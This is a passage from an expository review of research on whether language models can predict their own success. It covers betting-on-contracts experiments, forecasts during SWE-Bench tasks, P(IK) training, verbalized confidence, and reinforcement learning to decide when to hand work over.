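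For example, suppose a model at first accepts all the solvable tasks and 95% of the unsolvable ones, for a profit of 2.5 cents per contract. If it then raises its threshold for accepting tasks, and accepts 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the unsolvable ones, its profit rises to 20 cents per contract, even though it ranks the tasks exactly as before.

The other models that gained a lot, the remaining Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, did so mostly in the same way. AUROC rose a little for most models but fell for several smaller ones. More capable models tended to do better, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than every Sonnet model. Every model remained overconfident, with an average forecast still above 50% after eight contracts.

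It may seem odd that a model would decline half its contracts while giving itself a better than even chance on average. With equal gains and losses, any chance above 50% is worth taking. Barkan and colleagues explain this by risk aversion, which they estimated from the models' choices. They first grouped a model's decisions by how much money it had at the time, then found the stated chance that best separated acceptances from refusals in each group. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. At the threshold, *p*, a model with *w* dollars should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

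*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *u* is the value the model's choices place on an amount of money. If a model with no money had a threshold of 70%, for example, and we set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, then *u*(−1) would be −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. The model would be acting as if losing a dollar were 2.3 times as bad as gaining one is good.

All the models were risk-averse in this sense. The ones that did well made two errors that partly cancelled out, because their forecasts were too high but so was their threshold for acting on them. A different balance of rewards and penalties, or a different kind of task, could stop the errors from offsetting each other.

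Barkan and colleagues take the close match between forecasts and decisions as evidence that models reliably report their confidence. The format weakens this evidence somewhat, because the model wrote its decision right after its forecast in the same reply. We would expect the two to agree even if the forecast had little to do with how the model would otherwise choose.

The choice of tasks also limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. To give every model the same success rate, the researchers used only tasks that all the original models had solved (271) or all had failed (193). For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the few tasks that didn't fit this pattern. This excluded the 676 tasks on which the original models differed, the only ones that could have revealed a model-specific weakness. So the experiment measures how well models recognize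 tasks that are hard for all of them, and how sensibly they act on that.

Giving models their own scores from earlier tests did not reduce their failures in Wang's simulated jobs, where a model could do the work itself, use a tool or hand the work over. In the domains where they were weakest, the models went ahead and failed in 60.0% of cases without the scores and 60.5% with them. Adding an instruction on what to do with the scores lowered the rate to 51.4%. The rate fell to 14.3% when an outside system made the decision, but a failure counted only if the model had gone ahead, so taking work away from models lowers the rate almost by definition.

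Wang's interpretation is that models know their weaknesses but don't act on them. That seems inconsistent with the contract experiment, where decisions followed forecasts closely. The difference may come from the format, since Barkan and colleagues required a number before each decision. I would not rely much on Wang's exact percentages, because some figures in the text and tables disagree. The highest failure rate of any model is 0.937 in the text but 1.000 in the table.

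### Forecasts during long tasks

Barkan and colleagues expected a model to judge its chances better once it had started work. Their third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model fixes a reported problem in existing software. These tasks are closer to real jobs than the short Python problems, and they are too long for a reasoning model to solve in its reasoning before it gives its first forecast. The researchers told the ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, that the experiment assessed the accuracy of their forecasts and not their success at the task.

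All ten models were overconfident. As they worked, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less so. Working on the task didn't improve ranking much either. Only four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off) had a significantly higher AUROC for the forecast after submission than for the one after the first step.

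For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Barkan and colleagues trace this to how fast confidence grew. A Sonnet model quickly became confident on tasks it would eventually solve, and more slowly on tasks it would fail. Suppose both kinds of task start at around 65%. A little later the solvable ones are at 90% and the others at 70%, so the forecasts separate them well. By the end both are at around 90%, and the forecasts barely separate them. Forecasts made early in the job are therefore a better guide to when to step in than those made near the end.

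Several Sonnet models recovered some of this loss when the researchers asked for a last forecast after submission. The researchers worded this request differently, telling the model that the repository was about to be tested and asking whether the edits had fixed the problem. A model may judge finished work better than its own progress, or a reminder of the coming test may make it more careful, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

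Reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or AUROC, and sometimes did worse. This weakens one possible explanation for the poor results in the first two experiments, which is that the researchers had turned reasoning off. Reasoning might still help on short problems that a model can work through in full.

Barkan and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, so we don't know how people would do on the same tasks. They cite earlier work on trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better, with AUROCs similar to those in the coding experiments.

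### Rating a skill and judging a case

So far the models have been forecasting results on particular tasks, but a user may also want to know whether a model is good at a whole type of work before giving it any. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) examined both kinds of judgment. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had to predict yes-or-no facts from rows of a table, such as whether a patient has diabetes given their other survey answers. They did this "zero-shot", meaning without first seeing any worked examples. The 31 datasets covered medicine, finance, transport and social surveys.

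AUROC here instead measures how well a model does the task itself, such as how well its predictions separate people with diabetes from people without it. The models' average AUROC over the 31 datasets ranged from 0.66 for Mistral to 0.77 for GPT-4o.

The researchers described a dataset and the fact to be predicted, without showing any rows, and asked each model to assess its own skill in three ways: by predicting its AUROC, rating its confidence from 1 to 5, and rating it from 0 to 1. The three smaller models' replies had essentially no relation to how well they did, while GPT-4o's had some. Ren and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at anticipating their performance, but one model out of four is weak evidence for that, and the coding experiments showed no such pattern outside the Claude family.

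The spread of a model's predictions from row to row was a much better guide to its performance. A model that gives every patient a 30% chance of diabetes isn't separating the sick from the healthy. Across the 31 datasets, this spread accounted for 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUROC and 27% in Llama's. On a larger set of 316 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's average AUROC was 0.72, but it was 0.84 on the tasks where the standard deviation of its predictions was at least 0.4. There were clear exceptions, so a wide spread doesn't guarantee a high AUROC.

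This check needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for work that nobody has graded. But the user calculates it from the model's output, so the model has to do the work first. The model's own description of its skill left out information that its answers contained.

Judgments of individual cases were also more useful than the skill ratings. The researchers measured confidence as a prediction's distance from 50%, so 5% and 95% both count as confident. The predictions were poorly calibrated, with a median calibration error of 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama. On many datasets, they were either too high or too low at almost every predicted probability. Still, the confident predictions were right more often on many tasks, which is enough for a user to set aside the doubtful cases for a person to check. The AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones ranged from about 0.4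 on some tasks to nearly 0.9 on others.

A model's confidence was most useful for identifying errors on tasks the model was already good at. Where a model did badly, its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Abstaining when confidence is low therefore works best on tasks where it is least needed because the model makes few errors. Without graded examples, a user doesn't know in advance whether a new task is one of these.

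### Why one task is a poor guide to the next

Ren and colleagues tested whether a model's performance on some tasks indicates its performance on similar ones, such as predicting different facts in the same medical dataset. They made 285 extra tasks, in each of which they hid one column of a table and had the model predict it from the others. A model's average performance on these tasks was a poor guide to how well it predicted the fact that the dataset was meant for.

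This is because performance varied widely within datasets. Many contained some tasks with an AUROC above 0.9 and others below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in AUROC for GPT-4o-mini and 13% for Llama. The rest was between tasks that used the same table.

Much of this variation arises because some columns are easier to predict than others, whatever the model. In a survey, age and income may make it easy to guess whether somebody is retired, while the length of their journey to work depends on things the survey didn't cover. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard program for making predictions from tables, on labelled rows for each task, and divided the language model's AUROC by XGBoost's. The share of the variation that lies between datasets then rose to 53% for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for Llama.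 So the models seem to be better with some datasets than others, even after allowing for how predictable each column is.

The correction is rough because it can give a model that only guesses the same ratio as one that does far better. A model that guesses, scoring 0.50 on a task where XGBoost reaches 0.60, gets a ratio of 0.83, as does a model that reaches 0.80 where XGBoost reaches 0.96. Even if we take the corrected figures at face value, about half the variation is still between tasks on the same data.

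Some of the remaining variation is common to different models. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC on a dataset accounted for about half the variation in Llama's, and the two language models resembled each other more than either resembled XGBoost. Some tasks apparently suit language models in general, for reasons beyond how predictable the answer is. A user who had graded one model's answers would therefore know a fair amount about where another would struggle.

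This makes it harder for a model to learn its weaknesses from outcome labels. A lesson like "I do well on medical data" would be true on average but wrong for a large share of new medical tasks. To predict how well it will do on those tasks, the model would have to learn something more specific than the subject, such as whether the facts it has been given are enough to answer the question.

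## Supervised training to predict which questions will be answered correctly

In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic fine-tuned language models to predict which questions they would answer correctly. Later studies changed what the model predicts, when it makes the prediction and what it trains on.

### Learning from repeated attempts

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied two kinds of self-assessment in now-superseded Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is the model's estimate of the probability that an answer it has already written is correct. To measure it, the researchers show the model a question with one of its own answers, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and read off the probability of "(A)". P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the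 probability that it will answer correctly.

P(True) needs no extra training. The largest model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included examples from the same task marked right or wrong. Without them, almost every arithmetic answer got a P(True) above 50%. Someone who has only unmarked work can therefore use only the poorly calibrated version.

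P(IK) does need training. For each question, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write 30 answers and marked them all. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added a value head, a small extra output that turns the model's internal state at the end of the question into a probability, and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. The training penalty for a forecast *p*, when a share *q* of the attempts were right, averages

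−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

This loss is smallest when *p* = *q*, so it rewards honest probabilities, as the Brier score does. For the question with 20 right answers out of 30, a forecast of 67% gives a loss of 0.64, while 90% gives 0.84. The labels keep the model's success rate on each question, whereas a rule such as "solvable if one attempt in five succeeds" would discard it. The attempts came from the model before this training, so the fine-tuned copy predicts whether the original model will answer correctly.

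A model can often answer a question correctly without understanding it. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, pointed out to the team that a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three-quarters of the time if it picked at random. P(IK) should be high for that question, because it predicts only whether the model will answer correctly.

### From trivia to arithmetic, stories and code

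Kadavath and colleagues trained the 52-billion-parameter model only on trivia questions from TriviaQA. They then tested it on four kinds of task for which it had no outcome labels: arithmetic, filling in a missing word in a story (LAMBADA), writing Python functions, and school mathematics word problems (GSM8K). They trained another copy on trivia and all of these tasks except GSM8K. To score both copies, they counted the model as knowing an answer if more than half of its 30 attempts were right.

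| Test task | AUROC after trivia only | Brier score after trivia only | AUROC after four tasks | Brier score after four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Stories | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked questions better than chance on every unseen kind of task, but its forecasts were often far off. It ranked arithmetic problems almost perfectly, yet its Brier score was only a little better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Training on arithmetic labels greatly improved that score. On the stories, the model almost always gave low forecasts, and a constant 50% would have scored much better.

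The AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic is less impressive than it looks, because the problems ranged from 4 plus 9 to 622 × 363 − 596 and their difficulty is obvious from the question. Difficulty is less obvious in Python and GSM8K questions, so those results are probably a better guide to what carries over to real work. The AUROCs were 0.69 for Python and 0.62 for GSM8K, both well below what the model achieved on Python after training on Python labels. Larger models generally ranked questions from unseen tasks better than smaller ones did.

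The trivia-trained model's forecasts were mostly too low on unseen tasks. Training on four tasks improved calibration on GSM8K, but the forecasts there became too high. A developer therefore couldn't have corrected for the error in advance by assuming it would always go in the same direction.

Some further tests suggest that the model had learned more than which topics are hard. Its P(IK) for an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a relevant Wikipedia article before the question, even though they had trained P(IK) only on bare questions. Hints for GSM8K problems also raised P(IK), and correct hints raised it more than hints that led to a wrong answer. Hints taken from other problems lowered it. The topic stayed the same throughout, so P(IK) must have depended on something else, perhaps on how easily the model could find the answer in its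 prompt. That ease need not be specific to this model, since an article containing the answer would help any competent model.

### When the new questions are easier or harder

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, tested whether a model trained to state its confidence adjusts it when questions get easier or harder. They used OpenAI's GPT-3, which is also long out of date, and fine-tuned it to write a confidence after each answer, such as "Confidence: 61%". The roughly 10,000 training questions involved addition and subtraction. The target for each question was GPT-3's success rate on questions of that type, such as sums with a certain number of digits. An easy sum could therefore get a low target if GPT-3 usually failed on that type.

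One of the test sets contained questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. The mathematical concepts were new, but these were still short questions about numbers. These questions were much easier for GPT-3, with a median success rate of 65% across question types, compared with 21% in training. Lin and colleagues compared fine-tuned GPT-3 with a baseline that gave every test question the same forecast, the one that scored best in training. GPT-3 did better, with a Brier score of 0.22 against 0.34 and a calibration error of 0.16 against 0.31. So it became more confident on the easier questions without training on whether its answers to them were correct, although it was still underconfident.

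The results were worse on the other test set, which used multiplication, division and related operations and was slightly harder than the training set. GPT-3's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.155, about the same as the constant forecast's 0.153, and its calibration error was more than twice the constant's. GPT-3's answer probability, which needed no training on outcome labels, did better than both, with a Brier score of 0.104.

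Lin and colleagues also swapped the sets, training on multiplication and division and testing on the questions with several answers. GPT-3 then beat the constant forecast by only 0.04 on the Brier score, compared with 0.12 before, and its calibration error was 0.41. They note that success rates above 50% were rare in the new training set, though most of the test questions needed such forecasts. GPT-3 also seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in its training targets. A model's confidence may therefore fail to adjust on new tasks because its training targets never included the right number.

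To test whether GPT-3 could have been using obvious signs of difficulty, Lin and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the number of digits, the operation and the way the numbers were written. They compared it with a version of GPT-3 that expressed confidence in five categories instead of percentages. GPT-3 did clearly better on multiplication and division, with a Brier score of 0.127 against 0.177. On the questions with several answers, the simple model was nearly as good, scoring 0.297 against GPT-3's 0.290. The obvious signs don't fully explain GPT-3's forecasts, but they may explain a good deal of what carried over to the questions with several answers.

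### Judging a finished answer

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to judge whether an answer is correct after seeing it. They used LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each, all small models that newer ones have replaced. The training data were about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the untrained methods, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

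Their most successful method used LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original weights fixed. The original model answers the question, and the version with the added weights then judges the answer, so the training doesn't damage the model's ability to solve problems. A probe did worse on questions without answer options.

Kapoor and colleagues tested several kinds of novelty:

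- **Subject.** The training data contained almost no social science, but the predictions were about as good for social science questions in MMLU as for other subjects.
- **Format.** Models trained on multiple-choice questions could also judge free answers, and the reverse. Going from multiple choice to free answers was harder, as we would expect when the options disappear.
- **Solvability.** On questions with no known answer, the trained models gave lower confidence than untrained ones did, though their main training used questions with a single right answer.
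- **Kind of task.** The researchers also tried programming, which was the largest change.

On the programming problems, the models' forecasts were again better at ranking than at calibration. LLaMA-2 7B solved only 3.2% of the problems. Training raised its AUROC from 0.57 to 0.80 but also raised its calibration error from 0.41 to 0.46, which means its forecasts were far too high, given how few problems it solved. Mistral 7B solved 27.4%. Training raised its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.85 and lowered its calibration error from 0.70 to 0.21, though an average error of 21 percentage points is still large enough to mislead anyone who relies on the forecasts.

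These AUROCs are higher than the 0.69 that Kadavath and colleagues found for Python, but Kapoor's predictor is given the finished program, while P(IK) is given only the task description. Kapoor's method could therefore help a developer decide which programs to check first, but not which tasks to give the model.

To find out how much the predictions depended on the answers, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original marks. The model could then learn only which questions tended to get wrong answers. It did about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. So the trained predictor uses both the difficulty of the question and how well the answer fits the question.

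### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested whether self-assessment carries over to new subjects and to a different way of asking for it. They used GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, which are much more capable than the models in the earlier studies but no longer current.

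In the rating task, a model answers a question and then rates its confidence from 0 to 1. In the comparison task, it receives two questions, picks the one it is more confident of answering correctly, and then answers both. Among pairs where the model answered exactly one question correctly, the comparison score is the share in which it had picked that question. Chance is 0.5, so this score is on the same scale as AUROC.

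The training targets came mostly from how consistent the model's answers were. For each question, Steyvers and colleagues collected ten answers and found the share that agreed with the most common one. The target confidence was how often the most common answer was right among all questions with the same consistency, plus or minus a little random noise. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the most common answer might be right only 35% of the time when eight of ten answers agreed, so the target would be about 0.35. For the comparison task, the target was the question with the more consistent answers.

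When the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its raw consistency, which can be measured without an answer key, its AUROC was about the same as with the corrected targets, but its calibration error was higher by 0.27 on average. The model could learn to rank its answers without any marks, but it needed marks to learn how often they were right. These tests used new questions from the training collections. If the same holds elsewhere, a developer could train a model on the consistency of its answers to unmarked questions and improve its ranking of those answers, except where the model is consistently wrong.

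Training on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA greatly improved confidence ratings on new questions from the same collections. Training on GSM8K alone raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on new GSM8K questions from 0.53 to 0.76 and cut its calibration error from 0.75 to 0.04, while its accuracy hardly changed. Steyvers and colleagues had removed many of the questions with perfectly consistent answers, which left a harder set and probably made the untrained model look more overconfident than it would on the full collection.

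The new subjects were common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). All three used multiple-choice questions, a format the model had already seen in MMLU-Pro, although the number of options differed. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC and calibration error in the rating task after different kinds of training on the original three collections.

| Test collection | Untrained | Rating only | Comparison only | Both tasks |
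|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.15 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.15 |

Training on ratings raised AUROC by about 0.05 on the new subjects, compared with 0.17 on the original collections. Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on TruthfulQA, likely because GPT-4.1-mini gets about 80% of TruthfulQA right, compared with about 20% to 50% on the harder training sets. Before training, the model tended to be overconfident, but its confidence was fairly close to its accuracy on TruthfulQA. Llama's calibration error also rose on TruthfulQA, from 0.08 to 0.18, but fell sharply in medicine and law.

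Training on one of the two tasks did not reliably improve performance on the other. On the new subjects, comparison training did not improve GPT-4.1-mini's ratings, and rating training did not improve its choices between questions. Comparison training did slightly improve its ratings on the original collections, with AUROC rising from 0.52 to 0.60 on MMLU-Pro, but Llama showed no consistent gain there.

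Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns rating and comparing as separate routines, not as two ways of reporting one signal. But the model rates an answer after writing it and compares two questions before answering either, so the failure to transfer could mean that learning to judge a finished answer doesn't teach a model to predict success beforehand. Under either explanation, good ratings of finished answers would not show a developer that the model could choose which of two unmarked jobs it should be given.

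Training on both tasks gave better results than training on ratings alone. In medicine, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.79 and calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.15. In law, AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.66 and calibration error fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Llama's ratings improved by similar amounts on average, but its comparisons agreed slightly less with the consistency ranking than after comparison training alone (0.66 versus 0.69). The researchers suggest that training on both tasks encourages a model to use partly shared representations of uncertainty. A simpler possible explanation is the larger number of training examples, since combining the two full training sets would give more than twice as many as the rating set alone.

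### How much variety helps

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models on one collection and tested them on the other two. Training on trivia alone raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings on MMLU-Pro only from 0.53 to 0.55. Training on GSM8K alone lowered the AUROC of its ratings on trivia from 0.75 to 0.71. Trivia training also reduced the model's accuracy on GSM8K's math problems from 21% to 6%.

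They conclude that transfer works better when training covers several subjects. The results on the comparison task support this quite well. After training on one collection, agreement with the consistency ranking rose by only about 0.01 on average on the other two, for both models. After training on all three, it rose by 0.07 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.13 for Llama on the new subjects. The results on the rating task give weaker support. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average gain in AUROC was about 0.05 after training on either one collection or three, while for Llama it was 0.04 after one and 0.07 after three.

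These averages come from different test collections, and the models trained on three collections also had more training examples. GSM8K in the Anthropic study allows a fairer comparison, because neither model was trained on it. Adding arithmetic, stories and Python to the trivia training raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.62 to 0.75. But arithmetic is closely related to GSM8K, so the improvement may have come from training on a similar task rather than from variety in general.

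On this evidence, the benefits of supervised training carry over only partly to new subjects, and more varied training probably helps. Variety in difficulty may matter as much as variety in subject, since GPT-3 adjusted its confidence to easier questions much better when its training had included a wider range of success rates.

### Whose failures the models learned to predict

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues included a control with another model. Their models may have learned mostly which questions are hard for any model, which could also explain the improvements on new subjects. Consistency can be measured for one particular model, but a question that one model answers inconsistently may well get inconsistent answers from others.

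Kapoor and colleagues did run such a control. Mistral 7B, trained to judge answers, was better than LLaMA-2 7B at predicting which of LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right. They infer that what the models learn is probably not specific to the model making the prediction. The result is good evidence that any advantage LLaMA-2 had from judging its own answers was small. LLaMA-2 could still have had one, because Mistral is the stronger model and may have recognized more of the wrong answers by knowing the right ones.

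Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same design but were trained on different text. On trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly, each model's average P(IK) was higher for the questions it got right than for those the other got right, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points. The researchers also trained each model to predict whether the other had answered correctly. One model's failures were easier to predict when the predictor started from that same model, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.85. For the other model, the starting point made no difference. P(IK) therefore seems to have captured some information specific to the model, at least on trivia. The researchers did not repeat the comparison on arithmetic, stories or code, so we can't tell from it whether this information carried over to unseen tasks.

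## Reinforcement learning to decide when to solve and when to hand over

Supervised training on outcome labels can change the ability that the labels describe. Yang and colleagues measured this side effect and looked for a method that avoids it. They used reinforcement learning to train models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to answer it themselves (SELF-SOLVE) or pass it to a stronger system (DELEGATE). Like P(IK), this decision is a forecast from the question alone, but it is an action instead of a probability.

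They trained four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and two OLMo2 models with 7 and 13 billion, all small by current standards. Without training, a model's choice gave a user little information. Every model they prompted, including models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, chose to solve more of the 490 mathematics test questions than it answered correctly, and some chose SELF-SOLVE almost every time.

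### One question, step by step

If Qwen3-4B fails a competition problem on all five attempts, the problem gets the label DELEGATE, which stays fixed throughout training. Under the mathematics rule, one success would have made the label SELF-SOLVE.

The model then writes sixteen separate responses to the problem, each with a short analysis followed by a decision. Say fourteen choose SELF-SOLVE and two choose DELEGATE. The two earn +1 and the fourteen earn −1, so the average reward is −0.75. The training method, called group relative policy optimization, converts each reward into an advantage:

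advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The standard deviation is about 0.66, so each DELEGATE response gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each SELF-SOLVE response about −0.4. The update makes the two DELEGATE responses much more probable and the fourteen SELF-SOLVE responses slightly less probable. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the change. The reward depends only on the decision, not on the analysis.

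This calculation fails when all sixteen responses agree. If they all choose SELF-SOLVE, each earns −1, which is also the average, so every advantage is zero. A very overconfident model would then learn nothing from the questions it most needs to learn from. Yang and colleagues addressed this with a warm-up stage that used only questions on which the starting model's responses disagreed. For Qwen3-4B, that was 183 of the 2,260 mathematics questions. Without the warm-up, the 4B model's macro F1 was 0.70 instead of 0.80, and the 8B model chose SELF-SOLVE on 484 of 490 test questions.

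Yang and colleagues grade this problem again after training. If the model solves it even once, the label becomes SELF-SOLVE, and handing the problem over counts as an error.

A model earns the most reward by choosing the more probable label. Under the mathematics rule, SELF-SOLVE is more probable when the chance of success on one attempt is above about 13%, so a perfectly trained model would choose SELF-SOLVE for many problems that it would usually fail on a single attempt. Under the science rule, the threshold is 50%.

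### Keeping the ability to solve problems

Yang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three kinds of supervised training. In the simplest, the model learned to produce only the label. In the other two, it learned to write a justification before the label, from examples written either by the model itself or by a much larger model.

After training on bare labels, models kept on average only 33.7% of their accuracy in mathematics and 19.9% in science. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B kept more than 84%, while the other four models kept 13% or less. Models trained with justifications kept between 83% and 91% on average. After reinforcement learning, average accuracy was 100.8% of its original level in mathematics and 102.0% in science.

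The damage also made the model's self-assessment less accurate. As Qwen3-4B trained on bare science labels, its decisions agreed more with the original labels, which reflected its abilities before training, and less with fresh labels, which reflected its current abilities.

This doesn't show that supervised training has to damage a model's ability. The supervised runs used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times that of the reinforcement learning runs. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Yang and colleagues tried gentler supervised methods, all using justifications from the larger model. LoRA kept at least 99% of the models' ability, and a probe kept all of it because it leaves the model unchanged.

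Reinforcement learning still produced better decisions. In mathematics, it reached a macro F1 of 0.84 for the smaller model and 0.85 for the larger, compared with 0.73 and 0.75 for the best alternatives. The advantage was smaller in science, at 0.66 against 0.60 for the smaller model and 0.67 against 0.65 for the larger. In the main experiment, the largest Qwen model did worse in science with reinforcement learning (0.57) than with training on its own justifications (0.61).

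An unchanged average could hide gains on some questions and losses on others, so Yang and colleagues also compared individual questions before and after reinforcement learning. Across eight combinations of model, training subject and test subject, 4.5% of the labels changed. Measuring an unchanged model twice would change about 5.4% of them, because five attempts give a noisy label. With 32 attempts per question, they found a reliable change in the chance of success in 32 of 4,848 comparisons, and those changes were all in programming. They could still have missed small changes, but for these two models the labels stayed largely accurate throughout training.

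When a model can answer each question several times, checking how often its answers agree is a strong alternative to reinforcement learning and requires no change to its weights. Yang and colleagues had models answer each question five times, without further training, and treated agreement among the answers as confidence. For Qwen3-4B, this scored 0.78 in mathematics, almost as high as reinforcement learning, and 0.75 in science, well above the trained model's 0.64. They needed marked questions to choose how much agreement was enough. The trained model's advantage is that it uses less computation, writing only about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) per mathematics question to reach a decision.

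### Transfer to other subjects

The table gives macro F1 for two models after reinforcement learning on mathematics or science. No model trained on programming labels.

| Model and training | Mathematics test | Science test | Programming test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
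| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Models trained on science did almost as well on mathematics as models trained on mathematics, but transfer from mathematics to science was worse. After mathematics training, Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 in science, which is higher than 0.42 but about the same as the 0.50 that random decisions at a suitable overall rate score. The model had learned to hand over some science questions without learning which ones. Two of the three supervised methods did little better in the same test, scoring 0.52 and 0.53.

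The asymmetry may arise because difficulty is easier to see in the mathematics test, which mixes school arithmetic with invitational competition problems, so even a crude sense of difficulty helps a lot. The science questions all come from one collection. The label rule is also stricter for science than for mathematics, which would lead a model trained on mathematics to accept too many science questions. Neither explanation accounts for the smaller model's much better result of 0.63.

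Omni-MATH, the separate collection of competition problems, comes with difficulty ratings. Qwen3-4B, trained on mathematics, chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest group and 5.8% of the hardest, and its macro F1 was 0.67. The share it chose to solve fell steadily as the ratings rose, which shows that the model responds to difficulty in a new collection. People assigned the ratings without regard to this model, so the fall is evidence about difficulty that is common across solvers.

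The 722 programming problems differed most from the training tasks. They came from two collections of short Python exercises and from programming contests held after the models' original training data ended. Before reinforcement learning, the models handed over at most two of the 722. For the best transferred version of each model, macro F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for one and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the other, while programming ability stayed the same or rose slightly.

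Part of that rise comes from handing over more problems. Judging from the success rates that Yang and colleagues report, random decisions with the same numbers of SELF-SOLVE and DELEGATE would have scored about 0.46. The rest comes from handing over the problems that the model was more likely to get wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on mathematics, succeeded on 67% of the programming problems it accepted and would have succeeded on only 15% of those it handed over.

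The models still attempted far too many programs themselves. The same published rates imply that the four trained versions handed over only 20% to 35% of the programs they would have failed. A developer could treat DELEGATE as a fairly reliable sign that the model would fail, but could not rely on SELF-SOLVE to mean that it would succeed. Success on one new kind of task also does not establish a general rule, and experiments that leave out whole kinds of task have produced a contrary finding.

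### What shuffling can rule out

A model could do well on the mathematics test just by recognizing which collection a question came from. To test for this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions within each collection. For example, if a model had handed over 40 of the 90 invitational problems, the shuffled decisions handed over 40 of those 90 at random.

All six models scored higher with their real decisions than with shuffled ones, by 3.4 to 9.6 points on a scale of 100, so they had learned something about individual questions. But roughly 70% of Qwen3-4B's advantage over chance came from handing over a larger share of questions in some collections than in others. It scored 80.1 with its real decisions and 70.5 with shuffled ones, while random decisions score about 47.

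A similar shuffle on the programming problems produced scores far below the unshuffled ones. However, the contest problems still ranged from easy to hard within their collection, so shuffling also removed any benefit from noticing obvious signs of difficulty. We therefore can't tell from this test whether a model knows its own weaknesses or knows what is hard for models in general.

### What one comparison model can rule out

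For that question, Yang and colleagues used an other-model control. They had OLMoE-1B-7B, a weaker model from a different developer, write 32 solutions to each of the 722 programming problems, and had the Qwen models do the same. They then calculated partial correlations. For a decision *d*, the model's own pass rate *o* and the comparison model's pass rate *m*, the partial correlation between decision and own pass rate is

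(*r*<sub>do</sub> − *r*<sub>dm</sub>*r*<sub>om</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>dm</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>om</sub>²)),

where each *r* is an ordinary correlation between the two quantities named.

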